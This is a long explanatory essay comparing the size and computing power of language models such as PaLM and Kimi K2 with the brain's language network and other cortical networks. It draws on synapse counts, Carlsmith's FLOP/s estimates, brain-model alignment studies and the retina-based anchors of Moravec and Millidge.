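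The average language network and a trillion-parameter model such as Kimi K2 are about the same size when measured in bits, although the network has more than three times as many synapses as the model has parameters. The network's 3.3 trillion synapses would store about 1.9 terabytes at 4.7 bits each, or about 0.4 terabytes at one bit each. A trillion parameters of 8 bits take up one terabyte.

Synapses also can't be reused the way parameters can. A language model applies the same parameters to every token, so it can process a 1,000-token page all at once with one set of parameters. A synapse only affects the neuron it is attached to. If two patches of cortex need the same knowledge, each needs its own synapses to store it, so some of the 3.3 trillion are probably duplicates.

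Sometimes several synapses correspond to one parameter. Shapson-Coe and colleagues found that most connections between two neurons are weak, but that a few nerve fibres form up to 50 synapses on the same neuron. A modeller would probably represent such a connection with a single strong weight. These connections are rare, so they don't change the total much.

A neuron may do more computing than a count of its synapses suggests. It receives most of its signals on branches called dendrites, and signals that arrive close together on the same branch can have a larger effect than the same signals spread out. The effect of a synapse therefore depends on its neighbours, whereas a unit in a language model just multiplies each input by a parameter and adds up the results. Carlsmith reports that Beniaguev and colleagues needed an artificial network seven layers deep to imitate a detailed simulation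 of one cortical neuron. But he also describes a much simpler model, which treated all the dendrites as a single unit and predicted the voltage of a simulated neuron with over 90% accuracy. Both experiments used simulated neurons, and nobody knows how closely the simulations match real ones.

We could also ignore the tissue and estimate how much a person has to learn. *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) adds up the information in a speaker's knowledge of sounds, words, meanings, word frequencies and grammar. Nearly all of it is about word meanings, and very little is about grammar.

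If a speaker has learned 1.5 megabytes of information about their language, the average language network has about 270,000 synapses for each bit. That ratio is much too large to be explained by errors in the synapse count. The 1.5 megabytes is an estimate of the information that distinguishes a speaker of English from someone who hasn't learned it, in perfectly compressed form. It leaves out most of what a speaker knows about the world and the machinery for finding the right word in a fraction of a second. Brains and language models both store information much less efficiently, so the estimate is of little use for working out how large a model needs to be. It does suggest that most of a model's parameters, and most of the network's synapses, do something other than store the bare facts of a language.

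### From synapses to operations

Carlsmith's report is the usual source for the brain's computing power. He has a background in philosophy and consulted more than 30 experts. His main method multiplies three numbers:

1. The brain has 100 to 1,000 trillion synapses.
2. A signal arrives at each synapse 0.1 to 1 times a second, on average.
3. A computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal.

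Multiplying the low figures gives 10 trillion (10¹³) FLOP/s, and multiplying the high ones gives 100,000 trillion (10¹⁷). Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 1,000 trillion (10¹⁵) FLOP/s is enough to match the brain at any task, given the right software. He thinks there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed.

The low firing rate is one of the better-supported inputs, because signals use energy. One study Carlsmith cites estimates that neurons in the cortex send an average of 0.16 signals per second, and calculates that an average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. The third input, the number of FLOPs per signal, is much less certain. One FLOP is enough if a signal only adds a fixed amount to the voltage of the receiving neuron. Carlsmith chose 100 as the high figure to allow for complications, such as the way a signal's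 effect rises and fades over several milliseconds.

These figures estimate how much computing would be enough, and a machine might need far less. The simplest estimate for the language network is 3.5% of Carlsmith's figure for the whole brain, which gives 35 trillion FLOP/s, with a range of 0.35 to 3,500 trillion. Using 2.3% lowers the middle figure to 23 trillion. The top of the range is inconsistent with the synapse count because it assumes 1,000 trillion synapses in the brain. The language network's 3.5% share would be 35 trillion, three times as many as it has even at 500 million per mm³. It is better to apply Carlsmith's other two inputs directly to the network's 3.3 trillion synapses.

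| Estimate, in trillions of FLOP/s | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain | 10 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 3.5% of the whole brain | 0.35 | 35 | 3,500 |
| Directly from 3.3 trillion synapses | 0.33 | 10 | 330 |

People speak at about 150 words a minute, or a little over three tokens a second. At two FLOP per token for each parameter used, PaLM needs about 3.5 trillion FLOP/s to match that rate. Kimi K2 needs only about 0.2 trillion, which is less than the lowest estimate for the language network and about a fiftieth of the middle estimate from the synapse count. Both figures leave out some computation that grows with the length of the text the model is processing.

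Current models often write long reasoning before they answer, which takes more computation. If a model with Kimi K2's design wrote 100 tokens of reasoning for every token of its answer, it would need about 21 trillion FLOP/s to answer at speaking speed, twice the middle estimate for the language network. Whether to count the reasoning depends on the purpose of the comparison. A person who stops to think before speaking also uses other parts of the brain, which that estimate leaves out.

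The language network is probably busier than average while someone talks, so it would account for a larger share of the brain's operations than its volume suggests. Carlsmith's firing rates are averages over the whole brain, and the brain doesn't have enough energy for every area to be busy at once. Functional MRI can't measure how much larger the language network's share is, because the signal doesn't track firing closely enough.

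The estimates also depend on how much of each neuron's detail matters. For 350 million neurons, the simplest models of when a neuron fires, at 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s each, add about 2 to 5 trillion FLOP/s. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks the flow of charged particles through the cell's membrane, takes about 1.2 million FLOP/s per neuron, or about 400 trillion for the whole network. The most computationally demanding single-neuron models in Carlsmith's survey take at least 10 million FLOP/s per neuron, or at least 3,500 trillion for the network. If the language network needed this much detail, it would take more FLOP/s than Carlsmith's middle estimate for the entire brain.

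All of this is about running a system that already works, and training one takes far more computation. In one of Carlsmith's examples, an image-recognition model used about 10 billion FLOP to classify one picture, and training it took about a billion times as many.

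## Which part of the brain does the work a language model does

The average language network has about 3.3 trillion synapses. Comparing that number with the size of a language model is useful only if the network and the model do similar work. Both process language, but a language model also answers questions that most people have to think hard about, and people do much of that thinking outside the language network.

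### A language network in a vat

In *Language is widely distributed throughout the brain*, Drijvers, Small and Skipper imagine cutting the language network out of someone's brain, keeping it alive in a vat and feeding it text. They find it implausible that it would still understand language, and they use this to cast doubt on the idea that the network is a separate unit.

The vat tests whether the network is sufficient for language, whereas Fedorenko and her co-authors argue that it is selective and necessary for language. An eye, similarly, is selective for light and necessary for sight, but it isn't sufficient, because it can't see on its own.

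Casto and colleagues think the network recognises words, works out how they fit together and builds a rough representation of the sentence's meaning. This representation isn't tied to the exact wording, since paraphrases seem to produce similar activity. A network in a vat might therefore represent who chased whom in "The dog chased the cat", assuming the tissue went on working normally and received the text in the usual form. But it would respond just as strongly to well-formed nonsense, lose the beginning of a story after a sentence or so, and be unable to do arithmetic, such as working out the tip on an eighty-dollar restaurant bill.

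Both camps therefore expect the vat to fail, but they should disagree about how badly. If the language areas are mainly hubs that coordinate the rest of the brain, as Aliko and colleagues argue, they should be unable to handle even the dog and the cat when cut off from it.

Nobody can isolate the brain's language tissue and test what it does alone, but a small language model trained only on text comes fairly close. Casto and colleagues give early models such as GPT-2 as the clearest examples of systems that process language only shallowly. The match is imperfect because the tissue, unlike GPT-2, would have spent decades connected to a person's eyes, hands and memory.

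### Passing information to other systems

Casto and colleagues call the step from shallow to deep understanding "exportation". The language network passes its rough representation to other systems, which build a model of the minds, objects or places that the words describe.

The best evidence concerns how people reason about other people's minds. In many experiments, volunteers read a short passage and choose an ending that depends on what a character believes. The theory of mind network responds strongly during the part of the passage about mental states, but it doesn't respond strongly to a logically similar passage about a physical object. It also responds when volunteers only read and don't have to answer anything.

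The evidence for other systems is thinner. People use some frontal and parietal areas to predict how objects will behave, and these areas respond more to verbal problems about physical events than to those about social events. Preliminary results suggest that areas for recognising and navigating places respond to paragraphs about places. Reading "lick", "pick" or "kick" can activate areas at or near those that move the mouth, arm or leg, but researchers disagree about when this happens and whether understanding depends on it.

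The proposal could explain why some researchers find language nearly everywhere in the brain and others find it in a few cubic centimetres. If the language network exports information about families or kitchens to the areas that deal with those topics, we should expect a map like Huth's. Casto and colleagues leave those areas out of the language system because pictures and sounds can engage them too.

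They also hold that the language network always goes first. This is the proposal's weakest claim, because the very early sensory and movement responses that Aliko and colleagues cite leave little time for the language network to build a representation and pass it on. Functional MRI is too slow to settle the question, and no current method records the whole human brain with enough precision in both space and time.

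Casto and colleagues don't know how often exportation happens in everyday reading, or whether the language network sends each message only to the relevant system or to all of them. They expect more exportation when a text is longer or the reader cares about the subject. For example, someone listening to a doctor describe treatments for a disease will probably export more after being diagnosed with it than before. So the amount of brain tissue used to read a page of text may vary between readers, and from day to day for the same reader.

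In writing, unlike in reading, the language network has to receive a meaning from elsewhere in the brain before it can put it into words. A model that writes a legal argument has to produce the argument as well as the sentences, so comparing it with the language network alone would leave out part of its work.

### Command of language and use of language

Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, distinguish two kinds of linguistic competence. *Formal linguistic competence* is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns. It includes knowing that "the keys to the cabinet" takes "are" and that English allows "a beautiful five days in New York" but not "a days". *Functional linguistic competence* is the ability to use language to do things in the world, which requires reasoning, factual knowledge, keeping track of a situation and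 understanding other people.

The distinction between formal and functional competence comes from the brain, where the language network supplies formal competence and functional competence also needs other networks. For example, some people with severe aphasia can still reason. Mahowald and colleagues use the distinction to correct two common mistaken assumptions, that a system that writes well must think well and that a system that reasons badly must be a poor model of language.

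Language models acquired formal competence early. Mahowald and colleagues say it appears in models about the size of GPT-2 and then levels off. BLiMP tests models on thousands of sentence pairs, checking, for example, whether they give "The truck has clearly tipped over" a higher probability than "The truck has ever tipped over". A model trained on only about as many words as a child might hear scored 86%, and people score 89%.

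Matching models with the language network by function points to a far smaller model than matching by synapse count does. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 124 million parameters and the largest about 1.5 billion. If they do roughly what the language network does, the network has between 2,200 and 27,000 synapses for each GPT-2 parameter, compared with about six for each PaLM parameter. Part of the gap must come from things GPT-2 does badly. Its sentences are grammatical but often don't make much sense, and the language network also has to handle a person's whole vocabulary, in speech as well as print.

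Language models gained functional competence later and less evenly. When Mahowald and colleagues wrote, GPT-4 was reliable on sums with small numbers but not large ones, and models often lost track of objects in a story. Those findings are out of date. Language models in 2026 prove conjectures that had been open for decades, finish software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more, and plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision.

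A model can learn such things from text because people write down much of what they think, so learning to predict text also trains the model in what the text is about. Being able to calculate helps it predict the next word after "The square root of 1,764 is", and keeping track of what someone knows helps it predict the next word after "She hid the letter while he was out, so he still thinks it is in the".

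People use different parts of the brain for these jobs:

| What current models do | Brain network that people mainly use |
|---|---|
| Write grammatical, fluent text | Language network |
| Prove theorems and solve logic problems | Multiple demand network |
| Write and correct software | Multiple demand network |
| Plan a long task | Probably the multiple demand network, among others |
| Follow a long document | Default mode network |
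| Recall facts about the world | Areas that store general knowledge, in words or not |
| Work out what somebody believes or wants | Theory of mind network |

Most of these entries come from the review by Mahowald and colleagues, which doesn't cover planning. The multiple demand network is the obvious candidate for planning because it responds to so many kinds of difficult tasks, but imagining future events may well involve other areas too. The evidence for logic is better, because people with more damage to this network tend to do worse on standard tests of reasoning with unfamiliar problems. For general knowledge, the evidence comes from people with semantic dementia, who can speak but may no longer know that pumpkins are usually orange, even when they see a picture of one.

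Judging by the tasks it can do, a 2026 language model does the work of several brain networks, and the language network is one of the smaller ones.

### Predicting brain activity from a model

Another approach compares activity inside a model with activity inside a brain. Researchers use much the same method as Huth and colleagues, but replace the word counts with the numbers that one of the model's layers produces for each word of the story. They again use a statistical procedure to find the combination of numbers that best predicts the signal at each place in the brain.

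Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier (2024), in *fMRI predictors based on language models of increasing complexity*, used 28 models with 124 million to 14.2 billion parameters to predict fMRI signals from 49 English speakers who had listened to *Le Petit Prince*. Bigger models predicted the signals better, and the improvement was roughly linear in the logarithm of model size.

The improvement was also small. In the quarter of the brain where the signal was most consistent between people, making a model more than 100 times bigger raised the average correlation from about 0.40 to about 0.46. The share of the signal's variation it explained therefore rose from roughly 16% to 21%. Among the ten models with more than 3 billion parameters, size made no significant difference, although models that were better at predicting text still had higher correlations.

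Electrical recordings show a similar pattern. Ten epilepsy patients with electrodes on the surface of the brain for medical reasons listened to a 30-minute podcast of about 5,000 words. In eight of them, 160 electrodes picked up activity that followed the words. Among models with 82 million to 70 billion parameters, bigger ones predicted this activity better, but the gains stopped at about 7 billion parameters. A model with 66 billion parameters did worse than smaller ones. The podcast may have been too short to contain many of the rare constructions that only the biggest models handle well.

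In those recordings, the layers that best matched the brain came relatively earlier in bigger models. For a model with 20 billion parameters, the activity at most electrodes best matched a layer in the first quarter. Some researchers think the later layers specialise in choosing the next word, and others suspect that big models barely use some of them.

Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier found that the smallest models predicted brain activity in both hemispheres about equally well, while bigger ones predicted the left better. The difference is at most about 0.02 in the correlation, but it grows steadily with model size and doesn't appear in untrained models. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) reports that the difference develops during training at the same time as the model's command of grammar, and doesn't follow its progress in arithmetic, world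 knowledge or reasoning. This fits the idea that formal competence in models corresponds to the mostly left-sided language network.

The biggest gains from size, however, were in the left angular gyrus, toward the back of the parietal lobe, and in two regions on the inner surfaces of the hemispheres. All three belong largely to the default mode network and aren't specific to language. Gains in the frontal language areas and the middle of the temporal lobe were smaller. As models grow, they seem to become more informative about areas that process the meaning of a whole story, which suggests that the language network alone is too narrow a match for a big model.

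### Why good prediction doesn't show equal function

A match between a language model and the brain's signal is limited evidence that the two work alike. A model's layer produces thousands of numbers for each word, and the statistical procedure can combine them in whatever way predicts the signal. If the numbers contain any information that also affects the brain, such as how common a word is or what it refers to, some combination will predict part of the signal. The procedure doesn't check whether the model uses that information for the same purpose as the brain, or at all.

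Casto and colleagues mention that researchers have used artificial networks that process images to predict how the language areas respond to sentences. A network that only handles images can't read a sentence, so it can't be doing what the language areas do. The predictions probably work because pictures and sentences both reflect the structure of the world, so that dogs, for example, appear near leashes in both photographs and prose.

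Simple lists of word meanings also do surprisingly well. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) used brain recordings of people listening to *Le Petit Prince* in Mandarin, English or French. It compared language models that take account of a word's context with FastText, which gives a word the same numbers wherever it appears. The context-sensitive models explained some extra variation but didn't consistently do better. The results also hardly changed from one layer to the next, although earlier studies had reported that deeper layers match higher-level brain areas.

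Yang and colleagues conclude that much of the match between brain and model comes from word meanings, which the brain and every layer of the model represent in some form. Their design may have favoured this conclusion, because they averaged the signal within 416 large regions, which mixes language areas with their neighbours, and their main models were fairly small. In the podcast recordings, where each electrode covers much less tissue, context-sensitive models did clearly better than fixed word meanings. Context seems to matter, but perhaps less than the headline correlations suggest.

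*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) reaches a much harsher conclusion. Jia required a model to beat decoys, such as random numbers or the model's own numbers shifted in time so that they no longer lined up with the words. None of the 414 comparisons in the prediction test passed. The decoys matter because brain signals and many features of a story both drift slowly, so they can correlate by accident even when they are unrelated.

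This result is weak evidence against the studies that found a match. Only 35 of Jia's 414 comparisons gave a positive correlation, so the models mostly failed to predict the brain even before the decoys were added. That is very different from a correlation of 0.4 that disappears when tested against decoys. Also, 378 of the comparisons came from one set of magnetic recordings. Jia tested whether the method could detect a real match by using one brain recording to predict another. The test succeeded in one dataset but failed in the podcast recordings.

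Even a solid correlation doesn't show what the model and the brain have in common. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) reviews several ways in which models with similar scores can differ. For example, two models may score equally well using different parts of their internal representations, and only one of them may reproduce how brain regions relate to each other. So these studies are reasonable evidence that models and brains represent some of the same information about a text, but poor evidence that any piece of brain tissue does the same amount of work as any model.

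### Language units inside models

Researchers can also run a localizer on a language model. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models 240 sentences and 240 strings of nonwords, of the kind that volunteers read in the scanner. They recorded every unit, meaning each number that a layer passes to the next, and chose the 1% that responded most selectively to sentences. Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, has 131,072 units, so they chose about 1,300.

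These units behaved rather like the brain's language areas. They responded most to sentences and least to nonwords, and less to arithmetic and computer code than to ordinary language.

The researchers also set the chosen units to zero, which nobody can do to a person, and asked five of the models to continue "The quick brown fox". Before the change, the models finished the sentence correctly. Afterwards, one wrote "of An O of An O of" and another repeated the word "fool". Setting the same number of random units to zero left four of the five continuations unchanged, and the fifth model wrote "jumped over the lazy lamb". Removing as little as 0.125% of the units clearly hurt performance on grammar tests.

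AlKhamissi and colleagues chose to count 1% of the model's units as language units, just as Wolna and colleagues chose the top 10% of voxels. The 1% therefore doesn't measure how much of a model handles language, and it can't be meaningfully compared with the 2% to 3.5% of the brain's grey matter that the language network takes up.

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, think the experiment may not have found a language network. Some units in language models have values up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer. A search for big differences between sentences and nonwords will tend to pick out these units, regardless of their function. Models break when the values of such units are even slightly inaccurate, so setting them to zero would ruin a model's grammar along with its other abilities. Random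 units are a weak control because a random sample will rarely include many of these outliers.

Other experiments have isolated units for particular parts of grammar, which makes it less likely that disabling units simply breaks the whole model. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) describes 5,228 neurons in one model, 1.1% of its total, that respond to grammatical categories. Disabling them changed the category of the next word (from a noun to a verb, say) 41.2% of the time, compared with about 3.6% for random neurons. The effect was smaller in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), where removing the 1% of units most involved in a grammatical rule lowered scores on that rule by 7.61% on average, compared with 1.68% for random units.

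Hanna and colleagues used a stricter method. For each of ten tasks in five models, they looked for a circuit, the smallest set of connections between a model's components that keeps at least 85% of the model's performance on the task. They fed the rest of the model activity from a misleading text. If the task was to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are", everything outside the circuit received the activity produced by "The key on the cabinet". This tests whether a part is sufficient as well as necessary, as the vat would in a brain.

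Half of the tasks were formal, such as making a verb agree with its subject. The others were functional, such as remembering which box an apple is in. The circuits were tiny. The one for verb agreement used 0.71% of the model's connections on average. If models had a single language network like the brain's, the circuits for the formal tasks should share many connections. But for a typical pair of formal tasks, the shared connections made up only 15% of all the connections in either circuit, compared with 11% for a formal task paired with a functional one.

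A different measure, how well a circuit for one task performs other tasks, gave some support for a division. Circuits for formal tasks did better on other formal tasks than on functional ones, and circuits for functional tasks did better on other functional tasks. So there may be some shared machinery for grammar that counting connections doesn't detect.

The evidence for reasoning and social networks inside models is also mixed. AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for units that respond more to hard sums than easy ones, and for units that respond to stories about false beliefs. Removing these units hurt the matching ability more than removing random units did in only three of ten models for reasoning and four of ten for beliefs. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) finds a more consistent effect across 20 models. Removing the units for thinking about beliefs usually also damaged the models'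 understanding of what speakers imply but don't say.

The brain and the models differ most clearly in which abilities remain after damage. A person can lose most of their grammar and still do long division. When AlKhamissi and colleagues removed the language units, the models couldn't do any task, because every task reaches a language model as text. Nobody has found a part of a large model that does only what the language network does and that researchers could measure separately. A forecaster therefore has to compare the whole model with some part of the brain, and choose that part based on what the model can do.

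### Candidate counterparts and their size

Maps of the cortex give a rough idea of how big each candidate is. Yang and colleagues used the Schaefer atlas, which divides the cortex into 400 patches and assigns each one to one of seven networks. The visual and sensorimotor networks, which handle sight, touch, hearing and movement, have about 35% of the patches. The default mode network, which in this atlas includes most of the theory of mind areas, has about 23%. The network for controlling attention and effort, which corresponds to much of the multiple demand network, has about 13%. Some multiple demand areas fall in the network for directing attention to things in view, which has about 12%.

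The atlas has no separate language network, and most of the language areas lie inside its other networks. The table's figure for language therefore comes from the localizer. It is slightly higher than the share of grey matter because it is a share of the cortex, which is only part of the grey matter.

| Candidate counterpart | Approximate share of cortex | Model it would suit |
|---|---|---|
| Language network | 3% | One that writes fluent text and does little else |
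| Language, reasoning and social networks | 35% to 50% | One that also solves problems and works out what people mean |
| Everything but perception and movement | 65% | One that also draws on broad knowledge of the world |
| The whole cortex | 100% | One that also handles images and sound, or controls a body |

The jump from 3% to at least 35% is partly an artefact of mixing two kinds of measurement. The atlas assigns every patch of cortex to some network, while the localizer counts only the tissue in each person that clearly prefers sentences. Wolna and colleagues searched for language areas in regions totalling 251 cm³, and only 22.1 cm³ passed the test. If the reasoning and social networks also shrank by a factor of about 11 when measured person by person, they would take up 3% to 4% of the cortex, and the second row would fall to about 7%. That 7% is probably too low, because the language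 search regions were deliberately generous, and the atlas figure is probably too high.

The divisions between the rows aren't exact either. Many current models accept images, so leaving out the visual areas makes more sense for a text-only model. Knowledge of the world also isn't confined to one network, and people need the hippocampus, which isn't part of any of the seven networks, to learn new facts.

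## Arguments for comparing with the whole brain, with a part, or with neither

The possible counterparts for a language model range from about 3% of the cortex to all of it. Some forecasters compare models with the whole brain, others with one part of it, and some think the brain is no guide to machines. The choice depends partly on what is being forecast and on whether synapses and parameters have comparable functions, so scanning more brains won't settle it.

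### The whole brain as proof of what is enough

People who forecast AGI usually want to know when machines will be able to do all the intellectual work that people do. People do that work with whole brains, whose parts depend on each other. A whole brain evidently has enough resources for the work, but nobody has seen a small part of one do it. If this is right, the whole brain is the natural comparison, and forecasters don't have to separate language from thought.

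Many forecasts have a narrower target, though. Carlsmith expects that many tasks don't require the whole brain, perhaps including some that matter to AI developers, such as processing language, reasoning about science and understanding other people. He still uses the whole brain because he wants his estimate to cover everything people can do, and he suspects that some tasks, such as neurosurgery or calligraphy, depend on the cerebellum. He also doubts that leaving parts out would lower an estimate by as much as a factor of ten.

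That doubt is reasonable for the cases he considers. A few people are born without a cerebellum, and some reports describe their intelligence as mildly affected or normal, although other researchers dispute this. The cerebellum has about 80% of the brain's neurons but only about 10% of its mass, so leaving it out changes most estimates very little. Carlsmith also cites a study of 71 people who had surgery to remove or disconnect one hemisphere for severe epilepsy. IQ changed by less than 15 points in 34 of 53 patients. Leaving out a hemisphere would lower the estimate by half at most.

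The counterpart of a program that only had to write fluent text would be the language network, which contains 2.3% to 3.5% of the brain's grey matter and so is 30 to 40 times smaller than the whole. For a model that also reasons and understands people, the counterpart is somewhere between 7% and 50% of the cortex, a twofold to fourteenfold reduction. The choice between the whole brain and a part therefore matters less as a model does a wider range of work.

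The brain's parts depend on each other, so a forecaster who assigns one job to one area is simplifying. Even the primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, does more than process what the eyes see. In mice, its activity also reflects the animal's movement and its estimate of where it is in a maze. Carlsmith describes an experiment on monkeys in which the picture in front of the animal explained more than 15% of the variation in firing for only about half of 307 neurons.

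A part of the brain can depend on other areas without all of them belonging in a comparison with a model. A restaurant needs water, but nobody includes the reservoir when measuring the kitchen. A language model receives its text as numbers, so it doesn't need the tissue that turns light or sound into words. But some areas add to the meaning, such as those that might help a reader picture a Steinbeck character's face, and a forecaster should count them if the model has to do what they do.

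The claim that the brain's resources are enough is the best supported of the three, but Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s assumes the right software and doesn't cover training. A count of the brain's components can also greatly overstate the work they do. Carlsmith's example is the V100, a computer chip with about 20 billion transistors that can each switch about a billion times a second. Allowing one FLOP each time a transistor can switch gives 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, about 200,000 times the chip's real capacity of about 10¹⁴. If counting synapses is like counting transistors, the whole-brain figure is far too high. It could instead be too low if synapses and firing rates leave out something the brain relies on.

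Choosing the largest figure makes AGI seem further away, so it isn't the cautious choice if the worry is that AI will arrive before anyone is ready for it.

Comparing with the whole brain makes most sense when the target is a complete mind. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s as its benchmark for working out how many human-like minds computers could run. It acknowledges that brains don't do arithmetic on numbers, so any FLOP/s figure for the brain involves some translation.

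### Measuring the brain by the retina

We can also use a part of the brain to estimate how much computation it would take to do the work of the whole. If a computer can already do the job of some piece of nervous tissue, we can multiply the computation it uses by how many times bigger the brain is than that piece. Carlsmith calls this the functional method.

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, used the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. A million nerve fibres carry its output to the brain. Each reports on one patch of the image, signalling an edge or a movement there, and the retina handles about ten images a second. Moravec knew from his work on robot vision that a program needs about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement. The estimate follows in three steps:

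1. A million detections at 100 instructions each take 100 million instructions per image.
2. Ten images a second take a billion instructions per second.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so it needs 100 trillion (10¹⁴) instructions per second.

That is only 1,000 instructions per second per neuron, which Moravec admits is probably too few to simulate one. He was estimating the computing power needed by efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together, without simulating each neuron.

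The calculation assumes that a program that finds edges and movement does the retina's job. Neuroscientists have since found that the retina can also anticipate where a moving object will be, signal that an expected flash didn't come, adjust to changes in light and suppress vision while the eyes jump from one point to another. Neural networks trained to predict the pulses that the retina's output cells send when an animal looks at natural scenes need far more computation than Moravec's programs. One of them, based on salamander cells, takes about 10 million FLOP/s per output cell if 2,500 cells share most of the work, while Moravec allowed 1,000 instructions per second for each cell.

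The calculation also assumes that a given amount of brain computes about as much as the same amount of retina, but "amount" could mean mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, a look back at his forecasts, Moravec recalls that he first scaled up by neuron count and got 10 trillion operations per second, a tenth of his 1998 figure. Carlsmith tried all of these measures and found that the brain is between 1,000 and a million times as large as the retina, depending on the measure.

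| What the program has to do | FLOP/s for one retina | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Detect edges and movement (Moravec) | 10⁹ | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Predict the output of salamander retina cells | 10¹³ | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ |
| Predict the output of primate retina cells | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁷ to 10²⁰ |

The estimates span a factor of 100 million, and more of that range comes from what we require the program to do than from how we scale it up. Carlsmith suspects that the two neural networks use more computation than the retina's task requires. The salamander network uses about twice as much computation as an ordinary image-recognition program that processes larger images ten times a second.

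The retina may also be unlike the rest of the brain. It changes less with experience, has fewer connections and sends fewer signals backwards. Moravec thought the retina had probably evolved to do more computing for its size than average brain tissue, because vision is so important to survival. If so, his scaled-up figure is too high for the brain as a whole.

Moravec predicted that a $10,000 computer would be able to do 10 trillion operations per second by about 2020 or 2030. By 2020 a V100, which cost about $10,000, could do ten times that many. The lack of AGI by then doesn't refute his figure, because it was for running a finished program and nobody had such a program.

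### The same method in the visual cortex

Carlsmith also tried the functional method on the visual cortex, which is more like the rest of the brain. He used EfficientNet-B2, a network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories about as accurately as people do. It needs about a billion FLOP per picture, or 10 billion (10¹⁰) FLOP/s at ten pictures a second.

To get from there to the whole brain, he had to guess how much of the visual cortex's capacity goes into this kind of recognition, since the cortex also handles movement, depth and much else. He also had to guess how much more computation a program would need to recognise things as well as people do. EfficientNet-B2 handles 1,000 categories, while people probably know more than 10,000 and can recognise particular objects, such as their own mug. If a tenth of the visual cortex does this job and a human-level program needs 10 times the computation,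 the estimate for the whole brain is 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. If the job takes only 1% of the primary visual cortex and the program needs 1,000 times the computation, the estimate rises to as much as 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

He doesn't put much weight on these results and says the guesses may not even be meaningful. Inspired by a colleague's analogy, he compares them to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates, which may have no sensible answer, even a very rough one. But the estimates overlap with the 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ he got by counting synapses, and he takes this as weak evidence that the synapse-based estimate isn't much too low.

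Eric Drexler applied the method to language in 2019, starting from Google's translation system, which needed about 10¹¹ FLOP/s to translate one sentence per second. He assumed that translation uses 1% of the brain, so the whole brain would need about 10¹³ FLOP/s. Carlsmith lists this estimate but did not check it.

Here the choice of tissue has the opposite effect from the one it has on a task-specific anchor. Kimi K2 needs about 0.2 trillion FLOP/s to write at speaking speed. If it does the work of the language network, which has 2.3% of the grey matter, the whole brain would need about 9 trillion FLOP/s. If it does the work of half the brain, the whole brain would need only 0.4 trillion. A forecaster who matches a model with a small piece of tissue will conclude that the model is close to matching that piece but far from matching the whole brain.

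### Counting only the language areas

Millidge compared PaLM directly with the brain's language areas, without scaling up. He took these to be Broca's area and Wernicke's area, a region toward the back of the temporal lobe that textbooks link with understanding speech. Together they make up three of the roughly 50 areas on Korbinian Brodmann's map, which divides the cortex by how its cells are arranged. That is 6%, which Millidge thought sensible, if a little high.

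His figures don't match that percentage. By his own count the cortex has 16 trillion synapses, so 6% would be 960 billion, but he gives 400 to 700 billion, which is 2.5% to 4.4%. The error makes his estimate more accurate, because the language network is about 3% of the cortex as measured with the localizer.

At one parameter per synapse, Millidge's estimate is about the size of the largest models of 2022, such as PaLM and DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher. He concluded that language models were close to human level, within about a factor of ten. He thought this fitted their behaviour, because they wrote well but were bad at abstract logic and staying consistent, abilities that probably depend on other parts of the brain.

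The match is between only one pair of numbers, so it could just as easily be a coincidence as evidence for the whole approach. For the method to work in general, one synapse has to correspond to about the same number of parameters for every function of the brain.

### The same calculation for sight and hearing

Millidge did the calculation for vision and hearing too. He estimated that they take up about 30% and 7% of the cortex, respectively. Each row of the table compares his estimate with a model of the time that was good at a related task. Stable Diffusion generates images from descriptions, and OpenAI's Whisper turns speech into text about as well as people do.

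| Function | Parameters expected at one per synapse | Model | Model's parameters | Synapses per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 400 to 700 billion | PaLM | 540 billion | About 1 |
| Sight | 3 to 5 trillion | Stable Diffusion | 0.9 billion | 3,300 to 5,600 |
| Hearing | 0.7 to 1 trillion | Whisper | 1.6 billion | 440 to 630 |

The number of synapses per parameter is therefore not even roughly constant. A forecaster who used it in 2022 would have expected human-level vision to need models thousands of times larger than Stable Diffusion. The first version of DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, is much bigger, with 12 billion parameters, but still gives 250 to 420 synapses per parameter. Using the measured 9,400 synapses per neuron instead of 1,000 would multiply the figure in every row by about nine, so the ratios between rows would stay the same.

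Millidge wrote a later post about this problem. One of his explanations is that the comparison is unfair because image models can't do most of what the visual cortex does, such as following movement and combining the views from two eyes. This must be part of the answer but is probably not all of it, since even if image generation matched only 1% of the visual cortex's work, there would still be 33 to 56 synapses for every parameter.

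Duplication explains some of the rest. A program can apply one small edge detector across a whole picture, but the brain needs a separate set of synapses for each part of the visual field because the whole scene arrives at once. Words arrive one after another, so the same language tissue can process each in turn. We should expect the visual cortex to contain many more duplicates than the language network. Image generators like Stable Diffusion also save parameters by running the same network many times to refine one picture, but that saving wouldn't show up in a comparison of FLOP/s.

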